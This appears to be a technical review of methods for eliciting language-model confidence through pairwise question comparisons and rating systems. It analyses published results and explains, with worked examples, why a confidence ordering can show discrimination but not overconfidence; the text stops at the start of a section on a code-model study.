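When the model compares only some pairs of questions, some questions face stronger opponents than others. If two questions each win half their matches, the first against opponents with an average log-rating of about 1 and the second against opponents averaging about 0, their win shares are equal, but Bradley–Terry rates the first about one unit higher. In earlier work on language models as judges, cited by Xiong and colleagues, win shares and Bradley–Terry performed almost identically when the models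 had compared all pairs, and Bradley–Terry had a small but consistent advantage when they had compared only some.

A rough calculation shows why the advantage is small when opponents are random. Suppose the log-ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each question is in 30 matches. The average strength of a question's opponents then varies by about 1/√30, or 0.18, between questions. Randomness in the results causes an error of about 0.4 in each log-rating. Correcting for opponent strength removes only the smaller source of noise.

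Win counts fail when researchers mostly pair questions of similar strength, because each question then wins about half its matches, wherever it belongs in the ranking. In that case, researchers need one of the three rating methods. Unequal numbers of matches are easier to handle, since researchers can use the share of matches won instead of the count.

More comparisons help only up to a point. Xiong and colleagues' study of exam difficulty used 40 comparisons per question in its full design, but most models reached about 95% of their final correlation with the real results after 10 to 15. For the weakest judge, Gemma 3 27B, going from 5 comparisons to 40 raised the correlation on one exam only from 0.16 to 0.17.

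## Do the comparisons separate right answers from wrong ones?

Shrivastava and colleagues tested their rankings on five leading models of 2024, using 14 multiple-choice tests. Six cover graduate-level science (GPQA), medicine (MedQA), elementary science (OpenbookQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and social situations (SIQA). The other eight are subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and range from abstract algebra to US foreign policy.

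The paper compares the rankings with two alternatives. The first is stated confidence, which the model gives along with its answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is a form of self-consistency in which the model answers each question 15 times, stating its confidence each time, and a formula combines the results into one answer and one score. The table gives the selective accuracy AUC, averaged over the 14 tests. For the rankings, it uses the best of the three rating methods for each model.

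| Model | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Comparisons | Best rating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | TrueSkill |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | TrueSkill |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | Bradley–Terry |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% | Elo |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | TrueSkill |

Comparisons beat stated confidence by 3.5 points on average and self-consistency by 1.7. If a user kept only the GPT-4o answers above a confidence cut-off, 12.8% of them would be wrong with comparisons and 16.0% with stated confidence, averaged over all cut-offs. The gains vary widely between models. With comparisons, Llama did 6.1 points better than with stated confidence and 4.9 better than with self-consistency, while Claude did 1.1 points better than with stated confidence and 0.1 worse than with self-consistency. Shrivastava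 and colleagues think Claude gained little because its stated confidence was already good.

The results depended as much on the subject as on the model. With TrueSkill ratings, comparisons beat self-consistency by an average of 10 points on college chemistry and by more than 5 on both conceptual physics and GPQA. But self-consistency did better in 12 of the 15 pairings of a model with TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA or SIQA. This may be because chemistry and physics questions differ visibly in difficulty, since some need a long calculation and others only a remembered fact. Commonsense questions tend to look equally easy, and the doubt is about which of two plausible options to choose. Self-consistency can detect that doubt because repeated samples split between the options.

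More comparisons helped, though not always. The next table shows the comparison method's lead over self-consistency when both used the same number of model calls per question.

| Calls per question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 15 | 1.8 points | 4.9 points |

Stated confidence needs only one model call, so it does worse partly because it uses much less compute. Comparisons also need a batch of questions, while the other two methods can score a single question.

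### How firm is the lead?

Choosing the best rating method for each model after seeing the results favors comparisons. The effect is small if TrueSkill is used for all five models instead, since comparisons still lead self-consistency by an average of 1.6 points. With Elo for all five, the average lead is 1.2 points.

Tuning on spare questions may also help comparisons. Where Shrivastava and colleagues had at least 100 spare questions with known answers, they could choose among 64 combinations of settings for TrueSkill. They describe no similar tuning for self-consistency, but the prompt for stated confidence was the best of several from an earlier study.

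Shrivastava and colleagues give no margins of error, but their results for individual tests allow a rough check. If the 14 tests are treated as a sample of possible tests, TrueSkill's average lead over stated confidence is 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 5.0. Averaged over the five models, TrueSkill leads stated confidence on every test. Its average lead over self-consistency is 1.6 points, with an interval of about −0.4 to 3.6, so the true advantage could be zero. College chemistry alone supplies 0.7 of the 1.6 points. The published test sets for college chemistry and several other MMLU subjects have only 100 questions each, so these samples must have been smaller than the 250 questions per test that the paper reports.

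A further problem affects only the results against self-consistency. Stated confidence and comparisons rate the same answers, but self-consistency can replace an answer with one that the model gave more often or more confidently. The resulting change in accuracy may raise or lower its AUC, even if its confidence scores are no better or worse. AUROC is less sensitive to accuracy, and the results against self-consistency are different on that measure.

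| Model | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Comparisons (TrueSkill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |
| Average | 0.645 | 0.741 | 0.753 |

Self-consistency does best on three of the five models, and comparisons have a higher average only because of Llama. Without Llama, self-consistency averages 0.733 and comparisons 0.727. Both are still well above stated confidence, which averages 0.663.

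For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, comparisons have the higher AUC but self-consistency has the higher AUROC. This could be because self-consistency's answers are less accurate, or because AUC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. A wrong answer in first place lowers accuracy at every cut-off, while one in last place lowers it at only one. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report the accuracy of each method's answers, so there is no way to distinguish the two explanations.

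Llama's results suggest that accuracy plays a part. Self-consistency raised Llama's AUROC by 20 points but its AUC by only 1.2, while Claude gained the same 1.2 points of AUC from a 4-point rise in AUROC. On college chemistry, Llama's AUC was 10 points lower with self-consistency than with stated confidence. The most likely explanation is that combining the samples gave Llama worse answers. If so, the 4.9-point lead for comparisons on Llama overstates their advantage as a measure of confidence. This evidence is indirect, because average AUROC and AUC can diverge for other reasons when tests vary widely in difficulty. A cleaner experiment would apply all three methods to the same answers.

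*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that the better method depended on the measure. In a test of GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions, self-consistency had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had a lower (better) risk–coverage area (0.30 against 0.44). This area is the average error rate over all cut-offs, or one minus the selective accuracy AUC. With so few questions, both differences were well within the margin of error.

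It is therefore fairly safe to say that, for these models, comparisons separate right answers from wrong ones better than a single stated number does, but not that they do so better than repeated sampling. With an average AUROC of 0.75, comparisons still rank a wrong answer above a right one about a quarter of the time.

### Single choices without rating methods

The fine-tuning study by Steyvers and colleagues, whose latest version is *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, includes a second test of comparisons. Before any training, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B gave stated confidence on six sets of questions and compared pairs of questions from the same sets. The pairs never went through a rating method. Steyvers and colleagues scored each choice directly, in two ways:

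- **agreement with self-consistency:** how often the model picks the question on which its own sampled answers agree more
- **agreement with correctness:** how often it picks the question it answers correctly, counting only pairs with one right and one wrong answer

Agreement with correctness is on the same scale as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, so it can be compared with the AUROC of stated confidence. The table shows both for the untrained models.

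| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini, stated | GPT-4.1-mini, comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B, stated | Llama 3.1 70B, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO (expert knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
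| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Comparisons have no consistent advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones. They did better on four of the six sets for GPT-4.1-mini and on two for Llama. Steyvers and colleagues also report self-consistency from ten samples for the first three sets. It beat both methods in every case, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.80 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.80 to 0.86 for Llama.

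The two experiments differ in ways that favor the rankings of Shrivastava and colleagues, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. The models in the earlier experiment could see their own answers, while these models chose before answering. The earlier ratings also combined about 30 choices per question, which averages out much of the noise in a single choice. On the other hand, Steyvers and colleagues used only pairs of questions with unequal self-consistency, which should be easier to tell apart than random pairs. Llama's weak result also makes the larger Llama model's 0.856 look exceptional, and nobody seems to have repeated that measurement.

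GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.47 on TruthfulQA, slightly below chance, which is consistent with the poor results for comparisons on that test in the main experiment. The questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, and a model that has learned one may be surer of it than of an unfamiliar correct answer.

### Training on each task

Steyvers and colleagues then trained the models to report confidence better, using targets based on self-consistency, meaning how many of ten sampled answers agreed. For stated confidence, the target was the model's actual accuracy at each level of agreement. On MMLU-PRO, for example, a model might be right only 35% of the time when eight of the ten samples agreed, so it would learn to state a confidence of about 0.35.

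Training on stated confidence cut GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.61 to 0.05 on MMLU-PRO, from 0.75 to 0.04 on GSM8K and from 0.41 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. The test questions were new but came from the same three datasets as the training questions. AUROC rose by an average of 0.17. Accuracy hardly changed, so the AUROC gain reflects better confidence reports rather than better answers.

The starting ECEs are unusually high partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which reduced the accuracy of the most common answer on TriviaQA from 84% to 56%. Harder questions usually make a model look more overconfident, as the life-expectancy experiment showed.

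The models had not trained on TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA or LegalBench, so these benchmarks are a more demanding test. The table shows simple averages across the three for models trained on stated confidence, on comparisons, or on both.

| Model and training | AUROC of stated confidence | ECE | Comparisons: agreement with self-consistency | Comparisons: agreement with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
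| GPT-4.1-mini, none | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, stated | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, comparisons | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, stated | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comparisons | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, both | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

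As on the medical questions alone, each kind of training mainly improved its own task. For GPT-4.1-mini, training on comparisons changed the AUROC of stated confidence by −0.02 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.01). Training on stated confidence changed the comparisons' agreement with self-consistency by −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01). Their agreement with correctness rises slightly in the table, from 0.61 to 0.64, but Steyvers and colleagues estimate the overall change as zero (−0.02 to 0.03).

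Each model did better at both tasks after training on both than with no training. Training on both also worked better than training on a single task, except for Llama's comparisons. Those agreed less often with self-consistency (0.66 against 0.69) and correctness (0.65 against 0.68) after joint training than after training on comparisons alone.

On TruthfulQA, however, training on stated confidence made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama. Before this training, both models already answered about 80% of these questions correctly and were fairly well calibrated. Training on much harder questions may have made them too cautious, but ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

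Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw self-consistency instead of the matching accuracy. This version ranked its answers about as well as the one trained on accuracy, with almost the same AUROC. But while the accuracy-trained version's confidence was roughly right, this version's was far too high, with an ECE 0.27 higher, because the raw scores are themselves too high.

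### Does the failed transfer rule out a single inner confidence?

The model could use separate routines for the two tasks and still have one inner confidence, because training may have changed only how the model reports it. But the failed transfer is evidence that training didn't improve a confidence both tasks use, since that should have helped with both.

There are also some signs of transfer between the two tasks on familiar subjects. Training GPT-4.1-mini on comparisons raised the AUROC of its stated confidence on MMLU-PRO from 0.52 to 0.60, and training it on stated confidence raised the agreement between its comparisons and self-consistency on GSM8K from 0.61 to 0.66. Both changes were statistically significant, but with so many tests, a few such results are likely by chance. The gains from joint training also suggest transfer, but a model trained on both tasks sees more examples. A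 fair test of transfer would give the single-task models the same number of examples.

Researchers could compare the two tasks more directly without any training. If both depend on the same confidence, the same errors should appear in both, so a wrong answer with too high a stated confidence should also win too many comparisons. Researchers could also use the method from the experiments on declining to answer, changing a model's activations until its stated confidence in one answer falls, then checking whether it also picks that question less often.

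*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) suggests that even stated confidence can have more than one source. Yax and colleagues trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On topics held out of training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training. The comparison also involves a change of format, because the trained models gave their estimates through an added output instead of in words.

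Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence tracked accuracy or consistency. Accuracy is the probability the model gives the correct option, and consistency is how strongly it concentrates its probability on any one option, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On new kinds of arithmetic, which resembled the training questions more closely, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

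This difference matters most when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer, so that its consistency is high but its accuracy is near zero. On unfamiliar topics, the trained models were often very confident in such answers. Comparisons trained on self-consistency should have the same problem, because their training targets favor the more consistent answer even when it is wrong. If the numbers and comparisons do reflect a single quantity, it may be closer to consistency than to the chance of being right.

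Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, questions whether a model's confidence is about its own abilities. Moran collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 frontier models on six sets of questions and checked whether the more confident of two models also performed better. The relationship collapsed once Moran removed the questions on which all models agreed. Mathematics was an apparent exception, but the reasoning models were trying to solve those problems before judging their confidence.

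A shared sense of difficulty can still separate right answers from wrong ones, because questions that are hard for most models are usually hard for each of them. But it would not reveal errors that only one model makes. Moran's models judged questions rather than finished answers, so the finding is more relevant to Steyvers and colleagues' version of the comparison than to Shrivastava and colleagues', where the model can see its answer.

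In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on a different kind of comparison, judging which of two solutions to the same problem had the more trustworthy reasoning. This training carried over to the task of declining unanswerable questions. After further training in mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model had an F1 score on this task 5.6 points higher than that of a model without the comparison training. The F1 score combines how often a model declined when it should have with how often its refusals were justified.

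This result contrasts only partly with the failed transfer. Li and colleagues' models compared solutions to the same problem, with the correct answer visible, and learned from a much larger model's written judgments. They also trained on about 70,000 examples, while Steyvers and colleagues used 2,000 pairs from each set of questions. The improvement may come from learning to recognize sound reasoning, rather than from learning to compare confidence in two unrelated questions.

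### Evidence from newer models

There appears to be no published test of the comparison question on models released in 2026. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions, but with other methods: stated confidence, a second request for the probability that the answer is true, and agreement among repeated answers.

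Comparisons of other kinds can also do worse than scores. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ranked proposed matches between records, using either pairwise comparisons or direct confidence scores. At 99% precision, the comparisons found 0.7% of the true matches and the scores found 3.1%, although a weaker model made the comparisons.

The 2024 results give some reason to expect smaller gains on newer models. Llama, whose stated confidence had the lowest AUROC, gained most from comparisons, while Claude and GPT-4o, which had the highest, gained 1.1 and 3.2 points of AUC. The more recent models in Dai and Wang's study had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 from stated confidence alone, about as high as comparisons achieved in 2024, though on different questions. Comparisons may still help when stated confidences tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, stated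 a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions.

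## Why an ordering alone cannot show overconfidence

To calculate an overconfidence gap from comparisons, a researcher would have to work out the model's average confidence from choices that show only which of two confidences is higher. The argument that this can't be done has four steps:

1. A model's choice between two answers depends only on which one it holds with more confidence.
2. Changing all its confidences in a way that preserves their order therefore leaves every choice the same.
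3. Such a change can move the average confidence from below the accuracy to above it, or the other way.
4. The same choices, with the same right and wrong answers, therefore fit both an overconfident model and an underconfident one.

The first step favors the method by assuming that the model's choices depend only on its confidence. If length or subject also affects the choices, they carry even less information about confidence. The second step is the reason for using comparisons, because it lets them recover the order of a model's confidences even when the reporting scale is distorted. But inflating the confidences themselves without changing their order also leaves the comparisons unchanged, so the comparisons can't reveal the inflation.

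The third step has exceptions at the extremes. A model that gets every answer right can't be overconfident. On a four-option test, a model that picks the option it considers most likely should be at least 25% confident in it, so a model that is right only 15% of the time must be overconfident. Both conclusions follow from the accuracy alone, without the comparisons.

### Two models that make the same choices

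Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and both get the same seven right. The first holds its answers with confidences of 90%, 91% and so on up to 99%. The second ranks the answers in the same order, but its confidences run in equal steps from 40% to 60%. A simple formula converts one set into the other:

second confidence = 40% + (20/9) × (first confidence − 90%)

The first model's average confidence is 94.5%, so it is overconfident by 24.5 points. The second model's average is 50%, so it is underconfident by 20 points. Yet they choose the same answer in all 45 pairs, so they have the same preference graph, ratings and AUROC. A third model with confidences from 61% to 79% would also make the same choices, and its overconfidence gap would be zero.

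Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the result holds for any strictly increasing conversion. *proxymate* (2026) proves that such a conversion leaves AUROC and rank correlations unchanged. But the Brier score can rise, fall or stay the same, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes. This is because the score depends on how far each probability is from the outcome.

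Psychologists who use confidence forced choice accept the same limit. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022), in *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm*, describe an observer who overestimates how well they see. The overestimate multiplies the evidence behind every confidence judgment by the same factor, so it cancels when the observer compares two judgments on the same task. They describe the method as designed to be "immune to possible confidence biases". That helps researchers study discrimination, but it also means the method cannot test for overall overconfidence.

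Some richer sets of comparisons do determine probabilities. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott gives an example with three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. If someone is as confident in the first as in the other two combined, and equally confident in those two, the probabilities must be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This result depends on comparing one possibility with a combination of others, and even such comparisons aren't always enough. Probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 rank every possibility and every combination in the same order as 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10.

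The usual comparison question doesn't involve combinations. It doesn't even cover whether the model is surer that an answer is right or that it is wrong, which would show whether its confidence is above 50%. Comparing answers with events of known probability would do the same for other levels of confidence.

### Choice frequencies and distances

Repeated comparisons can reveal more than an order. If a model picks A over B 99% of the time but B over C only 55% of the time, A and B are presumably further apart than B and C. Bradley–Terry ratings are built on this principle, so they contain information about distances as well as order.

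But rating gaps are measured in units of the noise in the model's choices, so the same gap could separate confidences of 97% and 95% in one model and 80% and 50% in a noisier one. The gap also doesn't show how high the confidences are, since 42% and 40% are as far apart as 97% and 95%.

Mamassian and de Gardelle's equations show the same problem in people. When an observer has made the same perceptual decision in both intervals, the probability of choosing the first as the more confident one is

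P(first) = Φ(β × d / (√2 × σ))

where d is the difference in evidence for an unbiased observer, β is the factor by which the observer inflates it, and σ is the noise in their confidence. Doubling β has the same effect as halving σ. Choice frequencies therefore can't distinguish an overconfident observer from one whose sense of confidence is less noisy.

For a language model, a researcher could try to convert log-ratings θ into confidences with a formula such as

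confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × θ)))

Here a sets the level and b sets the spread. The table applies three pairs of values for a and b to the five-question example. In that example, the model answered A, B and D correctly, and the log-ratings were 0.96 for A, 0 for B, C and D, and −0.96 for E.

| a | b | A | B, C and D | E | Mean confidence | Mean minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
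| 3 | 1 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 94% | +34 points |
| 0 | 1 | 72% | 50% | 28% | 50% | −10 points |
| −1 | 0.25 | 32% | 27% | 22% | 27% | −33 points |

All three rows fit the choices equally well, as long as the noise in the third is a quarter as large. The second row treats each question's Bradley–Terry strength as the odds that its answer is right, which may seem natural, but it puts B, C and D at 50% only because the fitting method centers the log-ratings on zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends this centering because it minimizes the total variance of the estimated scores. That is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't show that the answers to B, C and D each have a 50% chance of being right.

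Economists face the same problem when they infer how much people value products from what they buy. Gao (2026) explains that the data typically can't identify the location and scale of an unobserved quantity separately, so economists often set the value of buying nothing to zero and fix the size of the noise. This is harmless when only relative values matter, but overconfidence depends on the location and scale themselves.

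A theory of the noise in a model's choices could in principle supply the missing probabilities. Suppose researchers knew that a model compares its answers to two questions by making ten hidden attempts at each and choosing the answer with more agreement among the attempts. They could then work backwards from how often it chooses each answer to the rates of agreement, which are on a probability scale. But they would have to learn how the model makes the comparison from its internal computation, because many other kinds of noise could produce similar choices.

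### Rescaled ratings are not probabilities

Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 does not make them probabilities, so subtracting the accuracy from their mean does not measure overconfidence. In the five-question example, the rescaled log-ratings are 1 for A, 0.5 for B, C and D, and 0 for E. Their mean would be 0.5 however many of the answers were right, because the ratings depend only on the model's choices between questions.

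If all five answers were right, the model would appear underconfident by 0.5. If only A were right, accuracy would be 0.2 and the model would appear overconfident by 0.3. In both cases, the measured overconfidence is 0.5 minus the accuracy. Any model whose ratings have this pattern will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if it can predict exactly how hard they are. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* uses this kind of subtraction for its relative measure of overconfidence.

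The mean isn't always exactly 0.5. It depends on how the ratings are spread out:

mean score = (mean rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

Elo keeps the mean rating over the whole set at its starting value, usually 1000, so the mean score depends only on the highest and lowest ratings. If the ratings run from 800 to 1200, the mean score is 0.5. If one of 250 questions then wins so often that its rating reaches 1600, the mean score drops to about 0.25. The model now appears much less confident overall because it preferred a single answer more strongly.

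The choice of method also matters. The next table uses the same ten comparisons and the original three right answers, so accuracy is 0.60.

| Score, rescaled from 0 to 1 | Mean | Mean minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rating | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Elo, A's wins first | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Elo, reverse order | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Strength, λ = 1 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Strength, λ = 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.39 |
| Square root of the first row's scores | 0.62 | +0.02 |

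The last row changes the result from underconfidence to overconfidence. Taking the square root of a rating is unusual, but it preserves the order, and nothing in the comparisons makes it less valid than the other scores. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), which is about search engines, states the general rule. When numbers represent only an order, any other numbers in the same order work equally well, so it is meaningless to add or subtract them, and the overconfidence formula does both.

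Life satisfaction researchers have a similar problem, because a step from 6 to 7 on a questionnaire may not mean the same as a step from 7 to 8. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends that they routinely report whether their results still hold when the scale is transformed in ways that keep the answers in the same order. Overconfidence calculated from rescaled ratings fails that test in an example with only five questions.

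### What an ordering and the right answers establish together

Once researchers know which answers are right, an ordering does show how well the model discriminates between right and wrong answers. Discrimination is often the better thing to measure when the confidence scale is doubtful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC instead of ECE because stated confidence and self-consistency may rank answers correctly even if their values are wrong.

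Shrivastava and colleagues do not clearly separate discrimination from calibration when they write that an ideal ranking, with every right answer above every wrong one, would reflect "a calibrated model's confidences". They also call relative confidences "more calibrated" than absolute ones, although they report selective accuracy AUC and AUROC, which don't test calibration. A calibrated model would reliably produce the ideal ranking only if its confidence in every answer were either 0% or 100%. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, three in ten should be wrong, and some of those will rank above right answers that it was less sure of.

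An ordering also identifies wrong answers that the model ranks above right ones, such as C over D in the five-question example. A wrong answer near the top of a list of 250 is worth investigating, since it may come from a misconception or an error in the answer key. But one such case doesn't show miscalibration. Suppose a calibrated model has 80% confidence in one answer and 60% in another. The chance that the first is wrong and the second right is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and the chance of the reverse is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. So when exactly one of the two is right, it is the lower-ranked answer 27% of the time.

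This figure is always below 50% for a calibrated model, because the answers it is surer of are right more often. So an AUROC clearly below 0.5 would show that a model isn't calibrated. A ranking whose top third was right 50% of the time and middle third 70% would show the same, given enough questions to rule out chance. The model would have to be overconfident about the top third, underconfident about the middle third, or both. An ordering can sometimes prove miscalibration, but it can't show which of these errors the model is making.

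### Confidence misplaced between topics

The same reasoning applies to topics. Suppose a model answers 80% of history questions correctly and 60% of chemistry questions. When asked which of two answers it is surer of, one from each topic, it picks the chemistry answer 70% of the time. If its average confidence is higher in chemistry, it can't be calibrated in both topics. The table shows three of the many possibilities.

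| Confidence in chemistry | Confidence in history | Gap in chemistry | Gap in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | +35 points | +10 points |
| 75% | 70% | +15 points | −10 points |
| 55% | 50% | −5 points | −30 points |

The model is overconfident in both topics in the first row, in chemistry alone in the second, and in neither in the third. All three rows have one thing in common:

gap in chemistry − gap in history = (difference in confidence) + (80% − 60%)

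The difference in confidence is positive, so the gap in chemistry must exceed the gap in history by more than 20 points. Similarly, Mamassian and de Gardelle conclude that when people compare decisions from two different tasks, researchers can estimate the ratio of the two biases but not either bias on its own.

The inference assumes, among other things, that the choices reflect confidence and not, for example, a tendency to pick questions whose answers are short or are exact numbers, which may be more common in chemistry. It also assumes that the difference in accuracy is not due to chance. With 100 questions per topic, the 95% interval for a 20-point difference runs from about 8 to 32 points.

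The easiest assumption to miss is that the topic that wins more comparisons has the higher average confidence. Suppose the model is 75% confident in every history answer, 80% confident in 70% of its chemistry answers and 10% confident in the other 30%. Chemistry still wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average confidence is 59%. The model would then be underconfident by one point in chemistry and five in history, so the gaps would differ by four points instead of more than 20.

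Research on happiness has the same problem. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes an influential argument by Bond and Lang that which of two groups is happier on average can depend on how feelings are assumed to translate into reported scores. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) gives the condition that rules out such reversals, first-order stochastic dominance. For the two topics, this means that the share of chemistry answers above any point in the joint ranking must be at least as large as the share of history answers above it. The example with confidences of 80%, 75% and 10% fails this condition because every history answer ranks above the bottom 30% of chemistry answers.

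Another design compares topics using questions that the model answers equally well. If it is right 70% of the time on both sets but is usually surer of the chemistry questions, its confidence is misplaced. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* used this approach with people judging two kinds of moving pattern. Performance was not perfectly matched, so the researchers checked how people's choices varied with the remaining difference. People were equally likely to choose either kind as the one they were surer of only when their performance on the favored kind was worse by 1.47 on the log-odds scale, roughly the difference between 85% and 57% correct.

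A ranking that works well within each topic can also fail across topics if the model is too confident in one topic relative to another. For example, a model might give ten history answers, eight of them right, and ten chemistry answers, six of them right. If it ranks every right answer above every wrong one within each topic, both AUROCs are 1. But if it also ranks all the chemistry answers above all the history answers, the eight right history answers fall below the four wrong chemistry ones. Only 52 of the 84 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are then in the correct order, so the AUROC for the combined list is 0.62.

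*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reports such effects in benchmark data. In 239 of 595 pairs of scoring systems, one system had the higher AUROC on every task, but in 66 of those 239 pairs, the other had the higher AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. The reversals disappeared when the researchers put each task's scores on a common scale without changing any ranking within a task.

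The main published results on confidence comparisons can't reveal misplaced confidence of this sort, because Shrivastava and colleagues made no comparisons between tests.

### Fitting the ratings to the right answers

Researchers can turn ratings into calibrated probabilities if they have enough questions with known answers. The simplest way is to divide the ranked answers into groups and use each group's accuracy as the probability that an answer in it is correct. If the top 50 of 250 answers are 90% accurate, a new answer with a similarly high rating gets a probability of 90%. Other methods fit a smooth curve or a rising series of steps. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines a calibration function as an increasing map from a score to a probability.

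Fitting corrects only the level of the scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point about models that grade text, where an increasing function can correct the scale of the grades but not a wrong order. A step-shaped fit may lose some of the order, because it gives every answer on the same step the same score. According to *Beyond ECE* (2026), this typically changes the AUROC slightly.

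The fitted scores can help someone decide which answers to check. They can treat a score of 90% as a 90% chance that the answer is correct, provided the new questions resemble the old ones and the model has compared them with enough of the old ones to put both sets of ratings on the same scale. If the new questions are harder, the scores will probably be too high, but that would be a failure of the fit and wouldn't show that the model itself was overconfident.

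A successful fit also doesn't show that the model was calibrated before fitting. Many different scores share the same ranking, but *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) notes that only one can be perfectly calibrated. The known answers determine which one. The two models with confidences of 90% to 99% and 40% to 60% have the same ratings and the same right answers, so fitting would give them identical scores. Those scores would average 70%, the models' shared accuracy, although their average confidences were 94.5% and 50%. With group accuracies as scores, the average score always equals the accuracy on the questions used for fitting, so the overconfidence gap on those questions is zero for every model.

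Absolute judgments, rather than the right answers, could set the level. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) does this for paintings. It orders them by experts' comparisons and pulls the scores of some paintings towards the experts' ratings from 1 to 5. A language model's stated confidence could set the level for its comparisons in the same way. The average of the resulting scores could then be above or below the model's accuracy, but any overconfidence they showed would come from the stated figures, including any inflation in them.

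## A study that measured overconfidence in code models this way

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, an October 2025 paper by researchers at Microsoft, used confidence comparisons to measure overconfidence. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with the least skill at a task to overrate themselves the most. The paper concluded that language models answering programming questions show the same pattern, but part of its evidence comes from subtracting accuracy from rescaled ratings.

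Justin Kruger and David Dunning described the effect in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), using tests of humor, grammar and logic. Participants in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people make mistakes and also lack the knowledge to notice them. For example, someone who doesn't know enough grammar to write a correct sentence also doesn't know enough to recognize an incorrect one.

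The code study tests whether models that answer fewer questions correctly are more overconfident, and whether a single model is more overconfident in the programming languages it is weakest in. These two versions of the effect need different evidence, because each confidence comparison involves only one model.

### Six models and 37 programming languages

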